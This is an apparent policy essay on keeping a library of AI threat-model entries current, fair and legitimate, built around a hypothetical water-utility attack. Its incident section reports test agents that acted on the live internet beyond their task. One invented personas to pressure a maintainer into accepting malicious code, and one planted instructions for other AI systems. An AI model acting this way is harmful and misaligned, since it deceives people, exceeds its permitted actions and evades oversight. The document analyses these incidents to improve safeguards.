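| Part of the entry | What could change it | Who decides | Regular review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor, steps and harm | A new kind of attacker, or a change in how utilities work | The approving committee, after consultation | Every year |
| How much AI helps at each step | A new model or test result | Technical editors, under rules the committee has approved | Every three months |
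| Assumptions | Trials, incidents and changes in defenses | Editors raise the problem and the committee decides | Every three months |

A change to the actor field can weaken an entry in ways that are easy to miss, so it should require a vote and published reasons. New ratings for step 3 mostly record measurements, and they would always come late if a committee debated each one.

The committee can instead agree on the rule in advance. For example, the rating for step 3 might rise to "a great deal" once any available model reaches the control network in three of ten runs. Editors would then apply the rule and issue version 1.1. Adding a new actor would require version 2.0.

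A change in a fast-changing field can still require a change in a slow-changing one. AISI found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. If it stays at seven months or less, criminals could download a model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by about July 2027. They could remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves, so they would no longer need to get past a company's. The custodian could already schedule a review of the assumption that attackers face a company's safeguards, and of whether even less capable groups now belong in the actor field.

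### From AISI's July 2026 incident to a revised entry

On July 28, 2026, AISI's security team noticed data leaving its research systems through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been testing seven models in 122 runs on simulated networks. In 10 of those runs, an agent had acted against real people and organizations on the live internet.

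Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert, found no resulting harm and published its account on August 4.

The test was partly to blame. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond its limits. But agents also misbehaved in runs with correct instructions. AISI could not tell whether the agents understood that their targets were real.

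Here is how a custodian might have responded, with an invented timetable:

1. By August 5, warn people. A custodian with an incident-sharing agreement could have heard from AISI on July 28, and any other would have learned of the incident on August 4. Before editing anything, it should alert evaluators who run similar tests. It should also suspend its own test for the utility entry if that test allows open internet access.
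2. By August 7, list the affected entries. No criminal took part in the incident, so the actor in the utility entry stays the same. The incident belongs in an entry about agents that exceed their instructions. If the library has none, the custodian needs to write one.
3. By August 14, publish an emergency entry, marked as provisional.
4. By mid-September, check the evidence. Reviewers would ask AISI for the agents' transcripts, and Anthropic and OpenAI for their own explanations.
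5. By early October, approve a full entry or withdraw the emergency one, with reasons.

The emergency entry could be short:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Actor | An AI agent in a test or research system that is trying to finish its task. No person intends harm. |
| Steps | The agent finds the intended route difficult, looks for another on the internet, invents identities and persuades someone to accept harmful code. |
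| How much AI helps | The agent carries out the whole attack. In July, a human reviewer stopped it. |
| Harm | None confirmed. Widely used software could become unsafe. |
| Evidence | AISI's account of 10 runs, and similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Assumptions | The agent has open internet access, its hacking filters are off and nobody is watching live. |
| Request to developers | Search the records of past tests for similar behavior and report the result. |
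| Version and expiry | 0.1, August 14, 2026. Expires after 90 days. |

Reviewers should treat the figure of 10 in 122 runs as evidence that the behavior is possible, but as a poor estimate of how often it would happen elsewhere. The reported counts imply that it occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35, so the average for all seven models hides a large difference between them. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

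The earlier incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic make a fluke less likely, and CyberScoop reported that another organization disclosed unsanctioned actions around the same time as AISI. But the OpenAI and Anthropic incidents also happened during tests, so they are weak evidence of how agents behave in ordinary use.

If the custodian had published only in April and October, as MITRE does with ATT&CK, August's news would have taken about two months to appear, and news from late October would not have appeared until April.

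Custodians can also learn from a mistake AISI describes. The institute had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced."

### Assumption tracking, triggers and expiry dates

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, propose a way to catch such lapses. Drawing on a workshop with 22 experts, they recommend recording each assumption with its evidence and a level of confidence. When news arrives, the people who maintain a model can then see which assumptions it threatens. For the utility entry, the record might look like this:

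| Assumption | Confidence | Where a change would show | What should trigger a review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginners can direct a capable agent | Low | Uplift trials and developers' usage records | A trial or a real case in which they succeed, or a good trial in which they fail |
| The group can obtain an agent and get past its safeguards | Medium | Tests of open-weight models | An open-weight model that completes step 3 |
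| The utility's defenses are typical for its size | Medium | Surveys of water companies and reports of attacks | Widespread adoption of better barriers between office and pump networks |

AISI might have avoided the July incident if it had also written down the assumption that agents with internet access would stay within their task. The arrival of a much more capable model would then have been an obvious reason to check that assumption.

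The workshop reached no consensus on how often to update the library. Participants generally agreed that changes in the evidence should trigger updates, and that a fixed schedule alone is not enough. A custodian who followed only a schedule could fall behind in busy months and waste effort in quiet ones. Jackson and colleagues suggest four triggers: a significantly more capable model, a new kind of attack campaign, new test results, and the failure of a core assumption.

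Relying only on triggers would also be risky. A developer facing an expensive retest has a reason to argue that a new model isn't "significantly" more capable. Several small improvements may matter together without any one of them setting off a review. Evidence may also be missing or late, since METR doesn't test every model and needs at least one to two weeks for each one it tests. A custodian should therefore use triggers for speed and keep the quarterly review in case nobody acts on them.

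For a triggered revision, the custodian's response time replaces T in the formula. If test results appear a month after a model's release and the editors take two weeks, the new rating is 1.5 months behind the release, which is about a third of the doubling time on AISI's figure.

Expiry dates help only if the custodian decides beforehand what happens when they pass. An ordinary entry should stay in force, labelled as overdue, because otherwise a developer that disliked it could get rid of it by delaying the revision. When a rating expires, developers could be required to assume that AI can perform the step until somebody retests it. Companies with good evidence to the contrary would then have a reason to share it. This might be unfair to small developers with weak models, so the custodian should accept a cheap test from them.

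Emergency entries should lapse, because the custodian publishes them without proper consultation. The custodian could extend an entry once if an important investigation is still under way. In the July case, AISI was auditing its past tests and discussing an independent review with METR, and the audit or the review could have changed the entry.

Revisions should sometimes make an entry less demanding. As Jackson and colleagues point out, most current risk models assume one attack against fixed defenses, while real defenders adapt. If water companies separated their office and pump networks more effectively, step 3 would become harder and the estimated chance of success should fall.

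### The cost of speed

A custodian that moves fast will sometimes act on weak evidence. Later work might show that July's behavior depended mostly on the unusual test conditions. In an emergency entry, the custodian should therefore request precautions that take little effort, such as searching old records, and leave expensive trials until reviewers have checked the evidence.

Tests written in a hurry also become useless or turn out to contain mistakes. METR released an enlarged set of tasks in late January 2026, and in its February progress report (METR, 2026) already called the set "nearly saturated", meaning that the best models could do almost everything in it. In March, METR corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities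 METR tracks were getting harder to measure.

Replacing a test makes results hard to compare over time. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, although none of the models had changed. Suppose the custodian added alarms to the mock utility network in version 1.1 of its test. If a new agent then did worse than its predecessor had on version 1.0, readers couldn't tell whether the agent was less dangerous or the test was harder.

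AISI limits each attempt at its shorter hacking tasks to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, so that results stay comparable. It acknowledges that this limit understates what the models can do, and it allows up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges. A custodian could likewise keep one test unchanged to show the trend and update another to show the current danger. Before retiring a test, the custodian should run several models on both the old and new versions, which would require developers to keep older models available.

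### Using AI to draft revisions

AI could shorten the delay in updating the library by reading incident reports every day, flagging the entries they affect and looking for contradictions between entries. Evaluators already use AI in similar ways. AISI combined automated scanning of its 122 runs with expert review, and METR uses language models to flag possible cheating in its tests, then has people check the flags.

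Writing a good test is harder to automate. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). This may change quickly, but for now people should design the tests that determine an entry's ratings.

A custodian might also ask AI to estimate an attacker's chance of success at each step. Murray and colleagues have experimented with AI-simulated experts, which cost much less than human experts and are always available. Jackson and colleagues describe promising studies in which such estimates closely matched those of human experts. Other research found that the estimates varied between models and were biased toward well-documented situations. This bias is a serious problem for the utility entry, because no one has documented an attack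 by five beginners.

The AI model would also be helping to judge the danger of models like itself. Jackson and colleagues worry that more capable models could strategically bias their answers. Even an unbiased draft would look suspicious if Anthropic's model had written the entry used to assess Anthropic. The custodian could compare drafts from several developers' models and publish which model worked on which field.

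Restricted entries need more care, because sending one to a developer's servers could reveal the final test to a firm being assessed. The custodian could instead run an open-weight model on its own machines, though that model would be some months behind the best ones.

In the July incident, one agent tried to plant instructions where it expected other AI systems to read and obey them. A drafting assistant that searches public code and incident reports could encounter similar instructions, perhaps planted by someone who wants an entry weakened. The assistant should therefore not be able to change the library, and a named editor should check the original sources before approving any revision it suggests.

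## Winning acceptance from the public, smaller developers and other countries

People may not use the library even if its custodian keeps every entry accurate and up to date. A startup may ignore entries that its largest rivals helped write, and a foreign government may distrust any library that the US government controls.

### Fair procedure and good results

Legitimacy has two parts, a fair procedure and good results. The procedure is fair if the people affected by entries can propose them, object to them and appeal against decisions. The results are good if the attackers and dangers described in the entries turn out to be the ones that mattered.

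The library's results will take years to judge, and a successful entry may prevent the harm it describes. If no gang ever disrupts a water utility, the reason may be that developers made their agents safer in time, or that the scenario was always far-fetched. A custodian can get earlier evidence by attaching predictions to entries, such as "an open-weight model will complete step 3 in three of ten runs by June 2027", and publishing how many come true. Until it has such a record, the only reason it can give people to trust the library is that its procedure is fair.

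Choosing which harms to include is partly a value judgment, so expertise can't replace that procedure. Suppose a custodian can add only one more entry. One candidate describes an attack with a one-in-1,000 chance each year of killing 2,000 people, which is two expected deaths a year. Another describes a fraud that would almost certainly take the savings of 50,000 people. Specialists can improve both estimates, but their training doesn't equip them to decide how many people's lost savings outweigh a death.

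### Harms the public would add

In their Council on Foreign Relations article, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that people will distrust an AI regulator if it tests only for the dangers that worry developers and intelligence officials and ignores concerns about jobs, privacy and inequality. A library built from the developers' current policies would be open to the same criticism, because those policies mostly cover weapons, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control.

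Hassabis had already argued for a narrow scope in his plan, which counts technical focus as a strength and leaves economic and philosophical questions to society as a whole. Leaving out effects on jobs is sensible, because no laboratory test can show whether a model will raise unemployment in 2028, whereas testers can count how often an agent reaches a utility's control network. A custodian that claimed it could test for effects on unemployment would lose credibility on the things it can measure.

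The argument is weaker for privacy. An entry could describe a stalker who gives an agent one photograph of a stranger and asks for the person's home address, and testers could measure the agent's success with consenting volunteers. Rigor would be a poor reason to leave this entry out, so excluding it would be a judgment about importance. A better rule would admit any serious harm whose steps somebody can write down and test. The custodian could then list the subjects it excludes and explain why.

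The Council on Foreign Relations article recommends reserving seats for public-interest groups and protecting money for assessments of privacy and other rights. The money probably matters more, because without it a representative could propose the stalker entry and win the vote, but nobody could pay for the test.

According to an article in Lawfare, 80% of American adults think the government should regulate AI safety even if progress slows. That is strong support for oversight, but it doesn't show which harms people would put first. A custodian could ask a randomly chosen panel of citizens to rank the candidate harms once a year, then explain where its own final list differs from theirs.

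### Smaller developers' complaints in August 2026

The White House's unpublished framework for reviewing new AI models shows how a safety process can lose the trust of companies outside it. A source told Nolan that only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework. Smaller and open-source labs worried that such frameworks would entrench closed models that customers saw as "government-approved".

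The framework appears to leave out open-weight models, and people disagreed about whether that helps the companies that develop them. Some thought companies trying to catch up would benefit from fewer obstacles. Others thought customers would switch to closed models that had passed a review. Even companies that work with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. Nolan names none of the labs, so it's hard to tell how many share these complaints.

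Two policy groups with different aims also objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, argued that a rulebook can't protect the public if only tech companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the process a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

Publishing the library would end the secrecy, but small developers would still face a commercial problem. If the custodian exempts them from month-long uplift trials, they avoid the cost but have no result to show customers. If it requires the trials, they may be unable to afford them.

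Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. Thomas would include startups that build frontier models so that they have a say in the rules. Thomas also warns that established companies would try to draw the boundary to their own advantage. Companies that deploy open-weight models would have to follow the supervising agency's rules without taking part in the self-regulatory organization.

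Thomas also suggests a registry of approved open-weight models, with publicly funded tests. A library could adapt this by letting any developer submit a model for the mock-network test for free. A startup's rating would then appear in the same format as OpenAI's.

### Would other countries use an American library?

Hassabis wants the United States to set up the first standards body and hopes that international standards will follow. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Hassabis wanted the body running by the end of the year and said the other major lab leaders agreed at a high level. The body's tests could apply to frontier models from any country. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* questions why foreign companies would submit to American approval and finds only one incentive in the plan, access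 to the American market.

Under Thomas's design, foreign developers would have to follow the rules but would have no votes or board seats. Thomas points out that foreign companies already list their shares on American exchanges under rules they didn't write. This is a fair defense of rules for selling in America, but it gives a German regulator no reason to use the library's entries to protect German water companies.

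The Council on Foreign Relations article expects Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to let an American industry-funded body judge international standards, and proposes reserving seats for allied governments. In an abstract included in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026), the legal scholar Kevin Frazier suggests that other nations may accept an independent system more readily than one the US government runs alone. Both could be right, because a private body would make other countries less worried about control by the US government but more worried about the influence of US tech companies.

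Allies had reasons for caution in 2026. In August, Axios reported that they did not know how the White House framework would work, and that it was unclear whether any foreign government could be a "trusted partner" with early access to models. The request to keep new models from Britain's AISI came in September.

A country would find it easier to use the library's text than to accept its custodian's authority. The utility entry would still need changes abroad, since it assumes defenses that are typical for a utility's size, and these may differ between Ohio and Kenya. The custodian could allow local versions as long as each lists its changes.

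Several international arrangements could give other countries more control. The international network of AI safety institutes could start soonest because its members already employ testers. The EU and nine countries, including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, launched it in November 2024, and members have since jointly tested models in several languages. But China was not a founding member, and the network has no authority over developers.

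An expert panel could represent more countries. Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, which summarizes the evidence on AI risks without recommending policies. For the first full edition, in January 2025, 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated an advisory panel, which included a Chinese and an American nominee. A similar panel would be well suited to choosing which harms belong in a library, but yearly editions would be too infrequent for rating steps. If the evidence were two months old at publication, the ratings would be about three doublings out of date just before the next edition, given AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months. Shorter updates between editions, which Bengio's team has also published, would keep the ratings more current.

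Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could have the widest political backing, but so far it is only an aim. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree on it during Britain's presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
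- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is used for good and kept from bad actors.

None of these creates a library, although independent experts would need scenarios to check developers against. AISI is due to publish details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The G20 includes the United States and China, so an agreement would reach further than the network does. But wording that both accept may be too vague for a tester to know which volunteers to recruit. According to ITPro, China has also called for a global AI organization open to all countries, instead of one led by the United States.

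Thomas cites a longer-term idea from Google's white paper, in which each country tests its own companies' models and recognizes other countries' approvals. Shared entries would make this much easier. If South Korea tested for misuse by expert hackers and America for misuse by beginners, neither could learn much from the other's approval. Each would also have to trust the other not to go easy on its own companies.

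### The constitutional limit on private rules

American law creates another problem if a private custodian's entries become compulsory. The private nondelegation doctrine bars the government from giving a private party governmental power without supervising how it uses that power.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) describes a coal law that let the largest producers and their workers negotiate wages and hours that would bind everyone in their district. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck it down because it let businesses regulate their smaller competitors. A startup could make the same complaint if the Frontier Model Forum's members wrote compulsory entries for the library. In 1940 the Court accepted a revised scheme, in which boards of producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them.

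The supervision need not be strict. In 2025 the Court upheld a telecommunications program in which a private company makes financial projections for a federal agency. It was enough that the company's recommendations could not take effect "without an agency's say-so, regardless of how freely given". Emory Law's *SCOTUS Analysis* notes that the Court left open whether private delegations need a special rule, because it found the company had only a subordinate role.

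Courts disagree more about enforcement. A private authority for horse racing can investigate people and fine them, subject to later review by the Federal Trade Commission. One federal appeals court found that this gave the authority too much independence, and another upheld the arrangement. Requests for the Supreme Court to review both decisions were pending in September 2026.

Frazier (2026), in *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI*, argues that the more power a private AI regulator has to bind unwilling companies, the more government supervision it needs. But each extra approval causes delay, and speed was one of the main reasons for using a private body.

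The Washington Legal Foundation, a group that litigates for free enterprise, objects on different grounds. *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) argues that FINRA itself violates the Appointments Clause, the constitutional rule for appointing federal officers, because it enforces federal law but its officials are not appointed as the clause requires. *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* (Berry, 2026) similarly argues that the directors of a private entity with government power must be appointed the same way as federal officers.

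FINRA still operates, so Morgan is challenging current practice. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) reports that in April a federal district court rejected a brokerage's broad challenge to FINRA. FINRA had already changed its rules after an appeals court objected that FINRA could expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the case.

These objections have little force against a purely advisory library. Frazier treats voluntary testing protocols and technical guidance as a different constitutional case from fines or blocked releases, and a developer that disliked the utility entry could simply ignore it. The legal risk depends on what the government does with the library:

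| How the library is used | Is private nondelegation a problem? |
|---|---|
| Developers choose to test against it | No |
| A federal agency reviews version 1.0 of an entry and makes it compulsory | Probably not, because the agency decides |
| A law makes developers follow whatever version the custodian has published most recently | Probably, because the custodian could change their legal duties alone |
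| The custodian fines developers that don't comply | Possibly, depending on how closely an agency supervises it |

It would be safer for the agency to approve each version of the library quickly than for the law to adopt the newest version automatically, though automatic adoption might appeal to a legislator who wants the library to stay up to date. Editors could still publish a new rating for step 3 within two weeks, as advice, and the agency could decide later whether to make it binding.

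### Objecting to the utility entry

A lawful advisory library may still seriously damage a company's business. A small developer could lose its customers because of a bad rating, so it needs a way to challenge the entry the rating is based on.

At a minimum, anyone an entry affects should be able to object without paying a fee. The objection would name a field, propose new wording and give evidence or reasons. People who neither drafted nor approved the entry would decide by a fixed date and publish their answer. Either side could then appeal once to a panel outside the custodian. Thomas would let companies take compliance disputes to the private body's board, then to the supervising agency and finally to a federal court. A library would need the agency and court stages only if its entries were compulsory.

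Frazier suggests that Congress set deadlines for reviews in advance and decide whether a company may deploy a model under temporary safeguards during an appeal. The rule on deployment during appeals matters a great deal for open-weight models, because nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

Suppose an American startup with 15 employees plans to release an open-weight model. The utility entry calls for a month-long trial, which would cost $200,000 for 40 volunteers at $5,000 each. The startup argues that the trial is pointless because criminals can already download a more capable foreign model. The dates and results below are invented.

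| Date | Stage | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| December 7, 2026 | Objection | The startup proposes waiving the trial for models that do no better than one already available. On the mock network, its model succeeded in 1 of 20 runs and the foreign model in 7. |
| December 9 | Publication and temporary rule | The custodian publishes the objection. The entry stays in force, and the custodian asks the startup to offer the model only through its own servers for now. |
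| December 21 | Comments close | A water company replies that beginners may find the startup's model easier to use, even if it is less capable by itself. |
| January 11, 2027 | Decision | Two reviewers accept the waiver for models that score below a fixed reference model. The actor and the steps don't change. |
| January 25 | Appeal | The water company appeals because the mock-network test involves no beginners. |
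| February 15 | Final answer | The outside panel keeps the waiver but tells the custodian to pay for one small trial comparing beginners' results with the two models. Version 1.1 records the change. |

The reference model has to stay fixed between annual reviews. Otherwise each developer could justify its new model by pointing to a rival's latest release, and the permitted level of danger would rise with every launch.

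The whole process takes ten weeks. A large developer might try to delay an entry by filing dozens of objections, but it would gain little because the entry stays in force. The custodian could also combine objections that make the same point.

Evidence won't settle every objection. If a water company says the entry understates the harm of several days without reliable water, since dialysis patients could die, reviewers can check the medical claim. But if the company says this harm deserves a more expensive test than an attack on a bank does, reviewers should send the question to the approving committee, along with the citizens' ranking.

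The custodian should also publish how often each kind of objector succeeds. If large developers won half their cases and water companies almost none, the reviewers might be biased, or the water companies might lack people who can write a good objection. The custodian could find out which by lending the water companies an experienced drafter.

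## Dividing the work among several bodies

A custodian that writes an entry, builds the test for it and grades the results has little reason to look for its own mistakes. The risk of accepting a developer's money also depends on the job. A developer gains some influence over the library by paying engineers to build a mock water network, but could gain far more by paying the people who decide what budget an attacker is assumed to have. Several proposals would therefore give these jobs to separate bodies with separate funding.

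### Specifications, tools and evaluation

In their July 2026 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy split the oversight of advanced AI into three functions:

- Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean. Only money from outside the industry would pay for them.
- Shared testing tools make different evaluators' results comparable. AI companies would pay for these through an engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.
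- Evaluation would go to institutions with a record of serving the public interest. For example, RAND could supply national security expertise and the Center for Democracy & Technology could supply expertise in civil rights.

This should protect independence better than rules about board seats, because a developer can't threaten to withdraw money it doesn't provide. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy would also put each company's funding and promise of model access in the same multiyear agreement, so that the company couldn't quietly withdraw either one.

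*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes that AI companies pay for evaluations through a common fund. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the evaluators, so a developer could no longer reward a lenient evaluator with another contract. If each company contributed 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, the largest would pay roughly $10 million to $50 million each.

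### Where threat models belong

The article doesn't assign threat models to any of the three functions. Most of an entry belongs with the specifications, because defining "tested" for the utility attack requires deciding who the attackers are. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, likewise starts test development with a risk model, which somebody then turns into questions that a test can answer.

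But the tools can change a threat model too. The utility entry assumes typical defenses, and the engineers who build the mock network have to choose specific alarms and barriers to represent them. If they add too many, every agent will look safer even though no one voted to change the entry. Since the developers would be paying for the network, the specification body should have to approve it before anyone uses it.

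MLCommons would need clear limits for the same reason. Like the Frontier Model Forum, it is a 501(c)(6) organization, and it relies on sponsors, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*. MLCommons' *AI Risk & Reliability* page describes plans for a testing platform that include defining benchmarks, running tests and managing results. Those plans would involve it in all three functions.

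People also disagree about whether testers should interpret their own results. Buck, of Redwood Research, argues in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that generating facts and analyzing evidence take different skills, and that one organization needn't do both. Buck finds it odd that proposals such as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) combine them. But Thurnherr and colleagues warn that interpreting a result can require detailed knowledge of how the test was developed. An editor who reads that an agent failed in ten runs needs to know whether the agent failed at the pumps or the network crashed. Evaluators could solve most of this problem by handing over full records with their scores, but those records take time to write and read.

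### Can industry money be safe?

The history of accounting standards suggests that a complete ban on industry money may be stricter than necessary. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, recounts that the profession's own bodies set up an international standards committee in 1973. It remained a club for a quarter of a century, and the SEC refused to recognize its rules unless the committee changed. In 2001 the standard-setters separated from the industry that paid for them by becoming full-time, giving up their ties to firms and drawing salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but nothing else. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the standards.

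Gadinis wants a similar board for AI, with auditors to verify that each lab follows the board's standards. The regulators' narrow veto would suit a threat-model library, because regulators could keep a developer's ally off the board but couldn't delete the utility entry. But the accounting reform took 28 years and needed pressure from a regulator. A ban on industry money would be simpler for the writing, which is cheap, but harder to extend to the tests.

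### Developers model, regulators judge

Touzet and colleagues describe SaferAI's plan, in which developers do the modeling, independent experts audit it, and regulators compare the results with set limits.

Here is an example for the utility attack, with invented numbers. Twenty criminal groups each make one attempt a year, and a successful attack costs $10 million. If a new agent raises each group's chance of success from one in 1,300 to one in 27, expected harm rises from about $150,000 a year to about $7.4 million. A regulator with a limit of $5 million a year would object. But if the developer assumed 10 groups instead of 20, expected harm would be about $3.7 million and the agent would pass.

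An auditor could question the number of groups but might have no better figure, since it was among the numbers that Murray and colleagues' experts disagreed about most. A shared entry could at least give every developer the same range, so that no developer gained by choosing a lower number.

Touzet and colleagues' survey of other industries suggests how a library could fit into their plan. Nuclear regulators require plants to show they can withstand a fixed list of severe accidents, such as a break in a major coolant pipe, while analysts also model a much wider range of scenarios. Banking regulators similarly test banks against fixed scenarios, such as a severe recession. A library could be the fixed list for AI, and each developer would still model the dangers specific to its own products.

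Touzet and colleagues doubt that any finite list could prove an advanced AI system safe, because nobody can foresee everything one might do. That is a good reason not to certify a model as safe just because it passes every entry in the library, but the library could still serve as a minimum standard.

The regulator's limit could also change for political reasons. Gadinis points out that since the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter* in June 2026, the president has controlled every federal agency except the Federal Reserve. A new administration could raise the $5 million limit to $50 million without changing the library.

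A single organization can sometimes keep duties separate. The US Navy's SUBSAFE program, which certifies that submarines can stay watertight and recover from flooding, keeps design, control of materials, and construction and testing independently checkable, all under Navy oversight. A single custodian could similarly have separate teams for writing and grading, though both would still answer to the same director and depend on the same budget.

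### What the workshop's experts wanted

Jackson and colleagues' workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance also covered how to divide the work. Their September 2026 paper reports the discussion in phrases such as "some participants argued", without votes or counts, and adds their own analysis. It is therefore more useful as a list of options than as a measure of expert opinion. It also isn't independent of SaferAI's plan, because Murray and Papadatos worked on both papers.

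Some participants wanted developers to produce at least the baseline risk models, which outside evaluators would check, challenge or extend using their own information. The paper warns against letting an organization help a developer and later audit it. Under that rule, SaferAI probably could not audit G42. Jackson and colleagues suggest research into assigning evaluators to developers at random, to keep them from becoming too close.

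Participants saw some appeal in coordinating the work the way the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does, by synthesizing many independent models. Several teams could estimate the chance of a successful utility attack, and a central body would publish the range of their estimates. But participants noted that the IPCC works by consensus, which has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. AI developers would also prefer low estimates.

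They also wanted a trusted third party, outside both government and industry, to collect sensitive reports. Their example was the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes confidential reports from people in aviation. The example doesn't quite fit because NASA, a government agency, runs the system, but it does show that people may talk to a public body that doesn't regulate them. Such a body might get the usage records needed for the utility entry.

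The workshop didn't settle on one design. Broad participation can make a library more legitimate, but it also makes agreement harder and gives interested parties more chances to apply pressure. A small specialist body can work faster but may struggle to win trust or get information. Jackson and colleagues conclude that different decisions may need different arrangements.

### The utility entry in a divided arrangement

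Suppose a system combines these ideas, and a water company proposes the utility entry to it on December 7, 2026. The times below are invented, and each handover to another body adds a week.

| Step | Who acts | Who can block it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propose | The water company, and the specification body logs the proposal | Nobody | 1 week |
| Draft | The specification body's writers, using developers' own risk models | Nobody, though developers can withhold records | 4 weeks |
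| Check | Outside reviewers, including a water engineer | Nobody, but the writers must answer every comment | 3 weeks |
| Approve | The specification body's board | The board, with published reasons | 1 week |
| Build the test | The tools body | The tools body, by delaying | 6 weeks, plus a handover |
| Run the test | Two evaluators that the common fund chose | A developer, by refusing access | 3 weeks, plus a handover |
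| Judge the results | The regulator | The regulator, by declining to act | 2 weeks, plus a handover |
| Revise the ratings | The specification body's editors | Nobody, if they follow the agreed rules | 2 weeks, plus a handover |

The board approves the entry on February 8, 2027, and the first revision appears on June 7, bringing the total to 26 weeks. A single custodian doing the same work in the same order would need 22 weeks. The four extra weeks are about a fifth of the time AI's hacking abilities take to double by AISI's estimate, or a third of the doubling time on METR's broader measure. A trial with beginners would take longer under either arrangement.

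Some of the delay is avoidable. If the evaluators sent their results to the regulator and the editors at the same time, the revision would be ready after 23 weeks. The tools body could also start building before the board approved the entry, but then its industry funders might learn about the test early and lobby against the entry.

The most serious obstacle is a developer refusing access to its models. The Frontier Model Forum supports outside assessment "in appropriate contexts", so a company can decide that the utility test isn't one of them. The funding agreements could require access to every model the entry covers, and a law could extend that duty to developers that hadn't signed.

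### If the main funder leaves

Suppose the whole system costs $20 million a year, of which $3 million pays for writing and revising entries. If a single custodian runs the system and loses a funder that gave $12 million, its director still has $8 million and can pay for all the writing by cutting back on tests.

Separate bodies can't move money between them as freely as a single custodian can move it internally. If AI companies stop paying for tools, the writers are unaffected. But if a foundation that gives the specification body $2 million leaves, the body loses two-thirds of its writing budget, and the ban on industry money prevents developers from filling the gap. Still, $2 million is easier to replace than $12 million, and savings of $3 million would cover the specification body for a year, while the single custodian would need $20 million.

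Dividing the work doesn't help much if everyone depends on the same coordinator. The Record reports that voluntary contributors supply about 90% of the material in the CVE list of software flaws, and that US tax money paid for only about 9.6% of recent entries. The list still nearly stopped in April 2025 because it depended on one government contract.

Several bodies may also depend on the same donor. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 public documents about their models. Developers ran 68% of them internally, and the same few foundations, companies and governments appeared repeatedly among the funders of outside evaluators. A foundation that funded both the writers and the evaluators would damage both if it withdrew.

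### If a developer disputes the entry

When several bodies divide the work, each can deny responsibility for a fault. Suppose a developer complains that a mock network is unrealistically easy to break into. The tools body could reply that it followed the library entry, the specification body could blame the engineers, and the evaluators could say they used the network they received. A single custodian couldn't shift responsibility this way, but it would be judging its own work.

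The CVE system offers a partial solution. Its numbering authorities, many of them software companies, issue the records of flaws. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Record Dispute Policy*, an objector first writes to the authority responsible for the record and can then appeal to higher levels. If the objection is valid but the authority won't change the record, a higher body labels the record "disputed", and readers can still see it.

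The system also makes it hard for a company to block a record about its own product. If the supplier refuses to request a record, MITRE can accept a request from the person who found the flaw. In one case the CVE Board discussed, a software company's numbering authority and another authority disagreed about whether a researcher had found a real flaw. The dispute went to MITRE, and the other authority eventually published the record.

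Formal disputes seem to be rare. runZero's *All American CVE Rejects* found that 120 of about 40,000 records labelled 2025 were marked as disputed. But some objectors may give up early. The policy gives an authority three business days to acknowledge a complaint, and the security company Plugin Vulnerabilities (2023) complained that an authority could ignore it.

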